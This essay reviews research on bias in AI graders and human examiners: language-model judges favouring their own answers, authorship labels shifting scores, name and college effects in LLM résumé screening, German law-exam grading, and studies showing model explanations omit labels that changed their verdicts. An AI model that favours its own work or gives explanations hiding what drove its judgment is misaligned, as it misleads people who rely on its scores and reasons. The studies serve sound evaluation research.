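No program can check HealthBench's medical criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five of the graders as the reference. They subtracted the reference score from the score each grader gave a model. To remove general leniency, they also subtracted the grader's average deviation from the reference across all models. Gemma-3-4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100, GPT-5 by 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5, while Llama 4 Maverick underrated itself by 0.2.

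Much of Gemma's apparent preference for its own answers may reflect poor grading. Four unrelated graders, from the Llama and Qwen families, also overrated Gemma's answers by 3 to 5 points, and Gemma underrated GPT-5, the strongest writer, by 12.5 points. A grader that can barely tell good answers from bad will give them all similar scores, and so will overrate the weakest writers. If the grader is one of those writers, it will seem to favour itself.

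GPT-5's 4.6 points are harder to explain this way, because no other grader overrated GPT-5 by more than 1.9. A gap of that size could decide the order at the top of a leaderboard. Still, GPT-5 may have been right in some cases where it disagreed with the majority vote.

### Votes for wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies mistook guessing for self-preference. Those studies counted how often a grader voted for its own wrong answer over a correct one. But a model that answered a question wrongly often can't judge other answers to it well either, so it may have to guess. Some of its votes would then go to the wrong answer whoever had written it.

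Their remedy is to replace the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and to see how far the vote changes:

self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer).

They applied this to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 evaluation pairs. The table gives a few of the results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For summaries, "wrong" means GPT-5 judged the summary the worse of the two.

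| Grader | Task | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for another's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General requests | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance. The last row comes from the researchers' reproduction of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's experiment. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were both more willing to vote for an inferior summary by another model than for one of their own. The 2024 paper's central example of self-preference therefore reversed once the control was applied.

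Roytburg and colleagues attribute the other 90% to the graders' uncertainty. This fits their finding that graders' votes were about as uncertain on another model's answers as on their own. But the average includes several large models that kept a preference of around 20 percentage points on MMLU, and others that had none or a negative one. Most of the models also date from 2024.

The 90% figure doesn't apply to GPT-5's ratio of 20 either, because Pombal and colleagues had already divided by the grader's errors on other models' failures. Their ratio therefore measures only the excess that Roytburg and colleagues were looking for.

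Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the grader. The results were similar, though less precise. This check bears on the legal distinction because a false belief about the answer should help both versions equally, so any remaining preference must come from a difference in reasoning or wording, or from authorship itself.

### Choices with no writing style

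Chae and colleagues removed writing style by giving ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, and having each model choose the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times. The choices contained none of the models' own wording, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a set of choices 50.7% of the time, where chance is 10%.

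In the first experiment, the models scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing who had chosen them. Seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average scores than the other sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's sets among the best. Qwen3.6-35B scored its own sets 0.90 points lower than the others.

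To separate quality from self-preference, the researchers fitted

score = baseline + S × (1 if the set is the grader's own) + grader's leniency + chooser's quality + quality of the particular set + error,

where S is the self-preference. With all ten graders, S was 0.18, small but statistically significant. Two graders, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, had given at least 81% of their ratings on each quality as one of two neighbouring scores. Without them, S was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The two probably caused the apparent preference in the same way as Gemma-3-4B may have on HealthBench, by failing to mark down weak work that happened to be their own.

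Dropping graders after seeing their scores would normally be suspicious, so the researchers also ran the analysis with all ten, letting S differ from grader to grader. They again found no significant preference on average. But the differences between graders were large, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the quality they scored. Some models may therefore favour their own choices and others disfavour them, even though the average is near zero.

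### What an authorship label does

In Chae and colleagues' second experiment, the graders received the sets with a label. For each grader, the researchers paired 40 of its own sets with 40 by other models that it had scored almost equally when unlabelled. They then presented every set once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", with three repeats. The average scores were:

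| Who really chose the set | Label: "your own" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Graders scored sets about 0.43 points higher when the sets were labelled as their own than when they were labelled as someone else's, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten graders showed this pattern. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six graders raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered scores for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their own label, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for other labels, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered scores for other labels more.

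This is the clearest case of reliance on authorship, because nothing else about the set changed. A blind spot can't explain it, since a grader that overlooks a contradiction in a set should overlook it under either label. The effect is also specific to the idea of "self", because neither label named a model with a good or bad reputation. (Labels naming experts or humans can move scores as well.)

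The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. So the label doesn't simply make graders more generous, though it should have no effect on feasibility scores.

Most benchmarks hide the author, so the label effect has little bearing on their results. It matters more when a developer has a model improve its own draft over several rounds and tells the model that the draft is its own.

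### Blind grading of medical answers

Ansari and colleagues found that models strongly preferred their own answers in blind grading. In their September 2026 study of doctors' questions, each of the eight models also ranked every set of answers from best to worst. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. Comparing ranks for the same answer avoids mistaking good writing for self-preference. On average, graders placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other models did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26).

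The ranks below follow from the study's differences and win rates, with 1 as the best.

| Grader | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other graders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
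| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Poor grading can't account for the largest differences. A grader that ranked answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. The other graders rank the two Qwen models' answers lower than that, so random ranking would make those models appear to favour their own answers. But it would make Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra appear biased against their own answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol's difference would be close to zero.

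The rubric made little difference. When the graders ranked answers to 100 of the questions without it, the average preference was 1.26. The results were less consistent for scores than for ranks. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower out of 5 than the other graders did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, which suggests that it marks all answers strictly. A tester who compared raw scores would have concluded that Terra was biased against its own answers.

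In a test on 200 of the questions, showing the graders which model had written each answer reduced the average preference slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. This seems to contradict Chae and colleagues' result, but the two tests used different labels. Chae and colleagues' label, "your own selection", directly identifies the work as the grader's own, while a list of model names does so only if the grader can recognise its own name.

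The blind preference must come from something in the answers. It could be a familiar style, a medical mistake that the grader also makes, or priorities that the grader shares. If GPT-5.6 Sol gives weight to brevity and good sourcing, it will tend to write short, well-sourced answers and score them highly. Rewarding shared priorities is closest to an examiner's ordinary discretion over how much weight to give each quality, and it doesn't require any reliance on authorship. These influences could have much less effect in Chae and colleagues' blind test, because a list of 20 ready-made sentences has no style and few facts to get wrong. The medical study has no doctors' rankings, so we can't tell from it how often Sol was right and the other graders wrong.

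When the same eight models ranked 200 simulated consultations, the preference was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on conversation length.

### Preference for the model's family

A grader could also favour other models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four older families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The graders made 9,312 pairwise comparisons, and none judged its own answers. Support for a family is its average share of the vote, so 0.5 means it won half the time.

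Comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measures answer quality, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. On this measure, the Qwen grader appears to favour its own family strongly, giving it 0.620 and the others an average of 0.460. The Yi grader appears to have no preference, with 0.497 for Yi and an average of 0.501 for the others.

Awuni and colleagues instead keep the writer fixed and compare graders:

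family preference = support from the family's own grader − average support from the other three graders.

| Family | Own grader | Other graders | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

Yi and Qwen have the same preference. It averaged 6.7 percentage points across the four families, and controlling for human judgments of quality did not reduce it. The true effect could be larger, because the researchers counted a pair as a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict, which happened for 55.4% of the verdicts.

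Familiar wording seems to be part of the cause. The researchers measured the probability each grader assigned to the words of each answer. On average, a word in an answer from the grader's own model family was about twice as probable as a word in an answer from another family. Adding this measure to a regression cut the effect of belonging to the same family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale. The researchers don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, since a model may also assign higher probability to good answers. If familiarity does cause it, the irrelevant feature would be style rather than authorship, and the grader would reward the same wording from a student.

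Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that AI graders can favour or disfavour their own answers. They had 20 models compare their own answers with others that two strong graders had scored within a quarter of a point of their own, out of 10. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, whichever answer came first. As a baseline, the same measure was taken for an arbitrarily chosen answer in pairs written by other models, and the result was 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%.

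That baseline corrects for graders whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but not for a style that every grader favours. LongCat may write answers that most models would prefer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may write answers that most would not. Having other graders judge the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues do, would settle whether such differences in style explain the results.

### Grading with an official answer

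In the study of Taiwanese exam questions, Lin found no preference among graders for answers from their own model family. On average, GPT-5.6 Luna's graders gave Luna's answers 0.874 of full marks and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Sonnet's graders gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. Both sets of graders scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher. A family preference would have made that gap wider among Sonnet's graders, but it was wider among Luna's.

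An official answer should remove many blind spots, because the grader no longer has to solve the question itself. GPT-5 had no official answer when it judged its own programs. Lin's use of official answers might explain why Lin found no preference, but 8 of the 24 questions had none, and most scores were near the maximum, which leaves little room for favouritism. Lin also tested only one model from each family. Comparing the two families' marks with and without the official answer would be a better test. If a preference appeared only without it, a shared blind spot would be the more likely cause.

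### Experiments that separate the two faults

Chae and colleagues' experiment isolates reliance on stated authorship by changing the label and keeping the content the same. Roytburg and colleagues largely remove the blind spot by comparing identical wrong answers. The coding and medical studies do neither. They compare how a grader treats its own work with how it treats other work, or with how other graders treat the same work. Neither comparison can separate the effects of a model's style, beliefs and authorship.

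Rewriting answers can separate style from content. In *Beyond the Surface*, another model rewrote both answers in each pair in the same lively style, with little change in meaning. The measured bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B's base version, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. A mistake about the facts would remain after the rewriting, so the reduction probably came from removing differences in wording. The remaining bias could come from either the wording or mistakes about the facts.

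The same approach could explain GPT-5's ratio of 20. A tester could start with the failed programs that GPT-5 wrongly passed, have another model rewrite them without fixing the bugs, and grade them again without labels. The two explanations predict different verdicts:

| Program that GPT-5 grades | If it relies on recognising its own work | If it shares a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Its own faulty program | Pass | Pass |
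| The same program rewritten by another model, bug intact | Fail | Pass |
| Another model's program with the same bug inserted | Fail | Pass |
| Another model's program with a different bug, rewritten in GPT-5's style | Pass | Fail |

The tester would have to run every rewritten program to confirm that it still fails the same test. Both faults could also be present, in which case GPT-5 would pass fewer of its own failing programs after the rewriting, but still a much higher share than the 1.9% it passed from unrelated models.

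## Do the author's name, dialect or status change the score, and are human graders any different?

Rubrics rarely mention the author's sex or ethnic origin, but discrimination law in many countries forbids schools and employers to treat people worse because of either, whatever the rubric says. If a name changes a score because of the sex or origin it suggests, the grader has used a forbidden consideration. Establishing this doesn't require an argument about the rubric's purpose, as it would for headings or length. Names are also easy to test because a tester can swap one for another without changing the answer.

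### Names on job applications

Economists have long tested employers by sending them matching applications under different names. Researchers now do the same with language models that screen applicants, and early tests found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the instruction still worked when the prompt looked more like a real employer's.

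The experiment used 111 real résumés from the information technology sector, with names changed to signal race (Black or White) and gender. A model acting as a recruiter decided whether to invite each candidate to an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and the results below are averages over the four. The realistic prompts added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

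| Prompt | Reply | Models | Lead of Black over White candidates in interview rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | All tested | About 2 points or less |
| Details about Meta | Yes or no | Mistral Small 24B | 11 points |
| Details about Meta | Yes or no | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
| Details about Meta | Reasoning, then yes or no | The same three | None measurable |
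| Details about Meta, top 10% only | Reasoning, then yes or no | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The gap returns |

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller. The largest average gap was 12 percentage points, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and warning. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about wanting people from all backgrounds caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted those statements.

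The same models treated the groups almost equally under a simple prompt, and three of them also did so under a realistic prompt if they reasoned first. Karvonen and Marks also cite a large study by An and others that included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1% to 2%. A single figure for a model's bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

Some of the variation could come from how many candidates a model accepts. Suppose a preference for one group adds 0.4 to the log-odds of an interview. If the model would otherwise invite 95% of candidates, the favoured group's rate rises to 96.6%, a gap of 1.6 points. If it would otherwise invite half of them, the rate rises to 59.9%, a gap of 9.9 points. A test would probably miss the preference in the first case, even though it is equally strong in both. A preference is just as hard to detect when a model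 rejects almost everyone. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly all candidates under the top 10% rule, so the researchers used an older version for that rule instead. Testers who report no gap should also report the acceptance rate.

The prompts also included no detailed job description, so the models had wide discretion, much like a grader who gives a single overall score. The hiring figures therefore don't measure how much a name would change the score on a narrow criterion.

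### Colleges, dialect and other clues

Removing names from résumés may not be enough to prevent racial bias. In another test, Karvonen and Marks left the names off and added a line to each résumé saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network for people in technology. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown and Emory). The two groups had comparable academic standing and were in the same two cities. Several models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

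A college can suggest things other than race, such as prestige, and an employer may properly consider some of them. The gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the part of the models' internal activity that tracked race in a separate set of examples, which is their best evidence that race was involved. Without such evidence, swapping one college for another shows that the college affected the decision, but not whether it did so for a permitted reason.

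Dialect may also reveal something about who wrote an anonymous essay. Earlier studies cited by Karvonen and Marks found that models can infer personal characteristics from the way someone writes. Nagl lists dialect among the features that should not affect the score of a legal answer. But if a rubric asks for standard written English, dialect grammar is relevant to that criterion alone.

Dialect should not affect an essay's marks for accuracy and evidence, because "Peel never had no choice" makes the same claim as "Peel had no choice". To test whether it does, speakers of the dialect could rewrite a set of essays, and the grader could score both versions. A model might produce a caricature of the dialect if it did the rewriting.

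Information about an author's status can change scores too. Chae and colleagues' "own" and "other" labels changed them, as did the notes about authors and reviewers in *Inside the Unfair Judge*.

### German law examiners

The largest body of evidence on this question for human examiners comes from the second German state exam, which lawyers take after their practical training. The written papers are anonymous, but in the oral exam a panel meets the candidate. Towfigh, Traxler and Glöckner (2018), in *Geschlechts- und Herkunftseffekte bei der Benotung juristischer Staatsprüfungen*, analysed the results of 19,883 people who took the state exam in North Rhine-Westphalia between 2006 and 2016. Software classified the candidates' names by origin. Grades run from 0 to 18, and the average overall grade was about 7.5.

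| Difference in grade | Written, anonymous | Oral, in person |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| The same, with equal grades in the first state exam | −0.05 (may be chance) | −0.13 (all-male panels) |
| Non-German names compared with German names | −1.11 | −0.95 |
| The same, with equal grades in the first state exam | −0.33 | −0.41 |

The rows for names also adjust for birthplace and citizenship, and the rows with equal first-exam grades adjust for age and exam date.

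Before any adjustment, the gap is slightly narrower in the oral exam, where examiners know the candidates' names, than in the written exam. Among candidates with equal first-exam grades, it is wider in the oral exam, but by less than 0.1 points. If examiners were marking people down for their names, the oral gap should be much wider. Most of the disadvantage therefore seems to arise before the oral exam, for example at school or university, or through some feature of the written papers. Towfigh and colleagues think handwriting may reveal something about a candidate's sex and origin. They proposed a study of this, but the state's justice ministry did not take it up.

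They also found that candidates with non-German names did 0.33 points worse in the oral exam than others with the same written grade. Imperfect measurement could produce some of this gap, so it may be weaker evidence against the panels than it looks. A written grade reflects both ability and luck. If one group has a lower average for reasons that predate the exam, its members who reach a given written grade will, on average, have had slightly more luck than others with that grade. They would tend to do slightly worse in the oral exam even if the panel could not see them. The oral exam may also test different skills.

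Towfigh and colleagues describe a smaller study in the state of Baden-Württemberg that initially found a similar gap by name. The gap in oral grades disappeared once the researchers adjusted for written grades and indicators of social and economic background. Towfigh and colleagues accept that they can't establish causes for most of their own findings, but they still think discrimination somewhere in the training or the exams is a likely explanation.

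They treat one result, the effect of having a woman on the panel, as causal. Only 35% of panels included a woman. When all the examiners were men, women whose written grades put them near the boundary of a grade band were 2.3 percentage points less likely to reach the higher band than men in the same position. When at least one examiner was a woman, there was no significant gap, because men's chances fell and women's rose marginally. A panel's composition should not affect the grade a given performance receives. The effect is confined to these borderline decisions, though, and having women on the panel made no difference to average oral grades.

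The panels also knew each candidate's written grades. Oral grades that would have left a candidate just short of a higher band were unusually rare, while grades that just reached it were unusually common. Panels were evidently raising oral grades to get candidates into the higher band, so an earlier grade affected the mark for a separate performance. An AI grader can't do this unless its prompt includes the earlier grade.

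Human graders sometimes favour women. Towfigh and colleagues summarise a French study of more than 100,000 marks in exams for teaching posts, which also compared anonymous written papers with oral exams. In mathematics, physics and philosophy, women ranked about 10 percentile places higher in the oral exam than in the written one. In literature and foreign languages, men gained 3 to 5 places. Examiners seem to have favoured whichever sex was rarer in the subject. The hiring models' preference for women in information technology fits this pattern, although nothing shows that it has the same cause.

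### Handwriting, jargon and length

Law examiners also respond to how an answer looks and sounds. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, studied 79 students from 16 American law schools who had answered the same question on contract law. Answers with poor handwriting or errors of composition tended to get low grades, and answers with legal jargon tended to get high ones. Answers also tended to get high grades if they concentrated on the major issues, or if they argued both sides while pressing for one conclusion.

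Handwriting is the least relevant of these, provided the examiner can read it. Using legal terms correctly is part of what a law exam tests, so essays with more jargon may have deserved their higher marks. Nobody rewrote the essays in different handwriting, so the weaker students may simply have had worse handwriting.

The evidence on length has the same limitation. ABA Journal's *Is verbosity rewarded in law school?* describes a study of more than 5,000 first-year exam results at Brigham Young University. An extra 923 words was associated with a rise in grade from 3.3 to 3.4, and some of that small rise must reflect additional points of law. The researchers also tested whether fast typists had an advantage, and found no significant relationship between typing speed and grades among the 201 students who took a typing test.

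All these differences are small compared with the disagreement between examiners. Nagl cites an experiment in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 German mock exam scripts. They had the model solution but no points scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on the 18-point scale. Seventeen American law professors who all marked one set of essays without a guide did little better. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, though the average of all 17 professors' grades reached 0.96.

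A candidate who is assigned a harsh marker can lose far more than the roughly 0.2 points that separate men and women with similar earlier grades. But candidates are assigned harsh markers more or less at random, so using more markers reduces the effect of harshness. It would not reduce the effect of a preference about names that the markers shared.

### Judges, students and models on the same appeal

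One experiment gave people and language models the same decision to make. The task was to judge a case, not mark an exam, but the experiment varied both a relevant consideration and an irrelevant one, as a two-arm test of a grader does.

The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn based it on a real appeal at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges the case file, with two variations:

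- **Precedent.** Half of the judges received an earlier ruling that such proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. The others received a ruling that it was necessary, which supported reversing it.
- **Sympathy.** The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the war's violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

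They later repeated the experiment with 91 law students. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination. Their regression, in simplified form, is

P(uphold conviction) = baseline + a × (precedent favours reversal) + b × (defendant is unsympathetic),

with separate values for each group. Someone who followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character would have a strongly negative a and a b of zero.

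| Group | a, effect of the precedent | b, effect of an unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | +15 points | +35 points |
| Law students | −32 points | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | −22 points | −6 points |

The judges responded to the defendant and showed no sign of following the precedent, while the students and GPT-4o did the reverse. The precedent's estimated effect on the judges was +15 points, which is in the wrong direction, but the 95% interval runs from −11 to +42, so it may be chance. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times and the judges only 40% of the time.

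Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than experienced human judges, since it decided like the students and few people would replace judges with students. They regard it as a strength that experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad result. This argument has less force for grading. A school that gives a grader a rubric usually wants it applied, and an examiner who passes a likeable candidate against the criteria has no comparable justification.

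### How far one appeal can be trusted

The two defendants differ in nationality and name as well as remorse. The judges may have been reacting to any of these, so the experiment can't separate sympathy from a preference between Croats and Serbs. Remorse might even be relevant, since the authors concede that a judge could treat it as evidence of the defendant's intent. And the precedent was only persuasive, so a judge who declined to follow it was not necessarily breaking the law.

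The groups are also hard to compare statistically. The human sample is 31 different judges, each with a limit of one hour, while the GPT-4o sample is 100 runs of a single model. Those runs show how consistent the model is on this file, but not how it would treat another defendant in another case.

Other models did not all behave like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran reran the appeal with six more, each at two temperature settings. The two that worked from summaries of the longest documents, as GPT-4o had, showed no effect of sympathy. The four that could read everything gave mixed results:

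| Model | Effect of sympathy on the decision |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | None at either setting |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Against the sympathetic defendant at one setting, none at the other |
| GPT-4.1 | In his favour at one setting, none at the other |
| Llama 4 Scout | In his favour at both settings |

Differences between the models are a likelier explanation than the authors' suggestion that summarising removed the subtle signs of sympathy. By their account, those signs appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Chance is also a likelier explanation for the results that appear at only one setting.

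The wording of the task also mattered. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, the defendant's character still had no significant effect, and the effect of the precedent disappeared. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it endorsed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often than the unsympathetic defendant's. They count this as a step closer to the judges because GPT-4o had become sensitive to sympathy. However, sympathy had the opposite effect on the judges, so GPT-4o was relying on the same irrelevant feature to reach different results.

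### Zero influence, or less than a human's?

A student who loses marks because of her name is not helped by the fact that a human examiner would have taken off more. Under the legal rule on forbidden considerations, an official can't excuse an improper reason by pointing to a colleague who relies on it more. The standard for judging whether a particular mark is sound must therefore be zero influence, subject to the usual question of whether the influence could have changed the result.

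No experiment can show that an influence is exactly zero, however. It can show only that the influence is probably below some limit. If a tester swaps the names on n scripts and a share f of the pass-or-fail verdicts change in one direction or the other, the 95% margin of error on the net shift is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(f / n).

At a flip rate of 6%, which random variation alone could produce, a test on 200 scripts has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 2,300 scripts. A school that reports "no bias found" after testing 200 scripts has not ruled out a shift of three points, so it should decide before the test how large a shift it is willing to miss.

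Comparing AI graders with people matters for a different decision, whether to use a model or a person as the grader. If an exam board rejects a model that shifts results by one point and keeps examiners who shift them by three, more candidates suffer. Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. Many judges also weighed the seriousness of the charge and the danger to the public. A statistical model that predicted the risk of flight could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. That model was much simpler than a language model, but the study shows that human decision-makers can also rely on factors the law excludes.

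A model should still have to be clearly less biased than human graders, because it repeats the same bias in every school that uses it, whereas a candidate who gets an unsympathetic panel in one exam may get a better one in the next.

We can't tell from the existing figures whether AI or human graders are less influenced by the author's identity. The 11-point gap for Mistral comes from changing the names on identical résumés, while the 2.3-point gap for all-male panels comes from real candidates who gave different performances. Towfigh and colleagues suggest having samples of examiners mark the same script in different handwriting. An exam board could extend this by giving its examiners and the model it is considering identical typed scripts under different names. Each examiner should see only one version of a script, because a person would remember the first.

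## Do the reasons a grader gives show what moved the score?

People who dispute a mark usually have only the explanation that came with the score, since few can regrade the answer a hundred times with one feature changed. People who challenge an official decision are in a similar position, and courts rely heavily on written reasons to find out what the official considered. Experiments show that an AI grader's explanation is weaker evidence of what affected the score, even though it can look much like an official's reasons.

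### How courts use reasons and records

Under the *Chenery* doctrine, American courts judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes how the US Supreme Court restated this rule in 2020. An agency may later expand on its original reason but may not add a new one. The Court reasoned that this keeps agencies accountable and spares litigants from having to respond to changing reasons. Later reasons also pose a problem of proof, because a lawyer defending a decision can often find a good reason for it whether or not anyone thought of that reason at the time.

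Other legal systems regulate what reasons must contain. When an Australian statute requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on important facts and refer to the evidence for them. The EU's Court of Justice treats inadequate reasons as a separate defect, even if the decision was correct. Nagl explains that German examiners must give candidates their main reasons but need not justify every point.

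Courts also look at the record, meaning the material the official had when deciding. In *Peko-Wallsend*, the departmental summary left out the true location of the uranium deposit, which was good evidence that the minister had not considered it.

A grader's explanation is more text from the same model, and the way the model produces it doesn't guarantee that it reports what affected the score. If the instructions ask for the score first, the model writes the explanation after the score is fixed. An official, by contrast, can usually remember at least part of what led to a decision and may have to defend their explanation later.

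### Labels that moved verdicts but not explanations

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether graders mention an irrelevant feature that changes their verdicts. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added an invented label for each text, such as that a human expert wrote it or that it dated from 1950. They then swapped the labels between the texts and asked again. The grader had to give its choice, followed by a brief reason.

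The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, graders chose the first text when it had the first label than when the labels were swapped.

| Labels | Answers, GPT-4o | Answers, Gemini | Stories, GPT-4o | Stories, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert or unknown source | 18 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human or unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
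| Human or language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown source | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The graders did not mention a label in any of their 3,400 explanations, which covered 100 verdicts for each of 34 combinations of grader, material and labels. They referred instead to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

With the date labels, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it was "new" and in 42 when it was "old". So at least 30 verdicts changed, and probably more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For each pair whose verdict changed, both explanations left out something the verdict depended on.

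The smallest effects are less certain, because even if five verdicts all changed in the same direction, chance would produce that about 6% of the time. A grader might also reasonably use a date to judge whether a scientific answer is outdated, since the instructions asked about correctness. But it should then have said so, and that explanation is hard to apply to a short story.

A follow-up found that some models do mention labels. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are some of the results:

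| Grader | Label | Material | Net shift in points | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Date | Answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Answers | −3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Gender | Answers | 2 | 0% |

A reader relying on Claude's explanations would miss a very large effect. Qwen's explanations would lead a reader to suspect an effect of ethnicity that barely appears in the verdicts, although a small net shift could hide changes in both directions. Qwen may be raising ethnicity and then setting it aside, as an official might do with an irrelevant fact. Its remarks are a good reason to test for an effect, but they don't prove one.

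On average across all labels and models, graders mentioned the label in about 10% of explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories, although the labels shifted their judgments more for stories. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and they compared two texts without a detailed rubric. Newer graders that score each criterion separately might explain their scores better, but that would need testing.

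### Explanations that changed when the verdict did not

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, set a stricter standard, under which irrelevant labels should change neither the verdict nor the explanation. If X is the texts, C the labels, r the verdict and φ(e) some measurable property of the explanation, the standard is

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X].

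If the texts stay the same, adding or changing the labels should not affect how often each verdict occurs or the average explanation. The researchers describe this as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A grader could pass this test by giving the same false reason every time.

Five small open models compared 1,000 pairs of summaries under five conditions: no labels, correct labels showing whether a language model or older software wrote each summary, reversed labels, an uninformative badge, and reversed labels followed by the correct ones. In most of the experiments, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so they differed little in quality.

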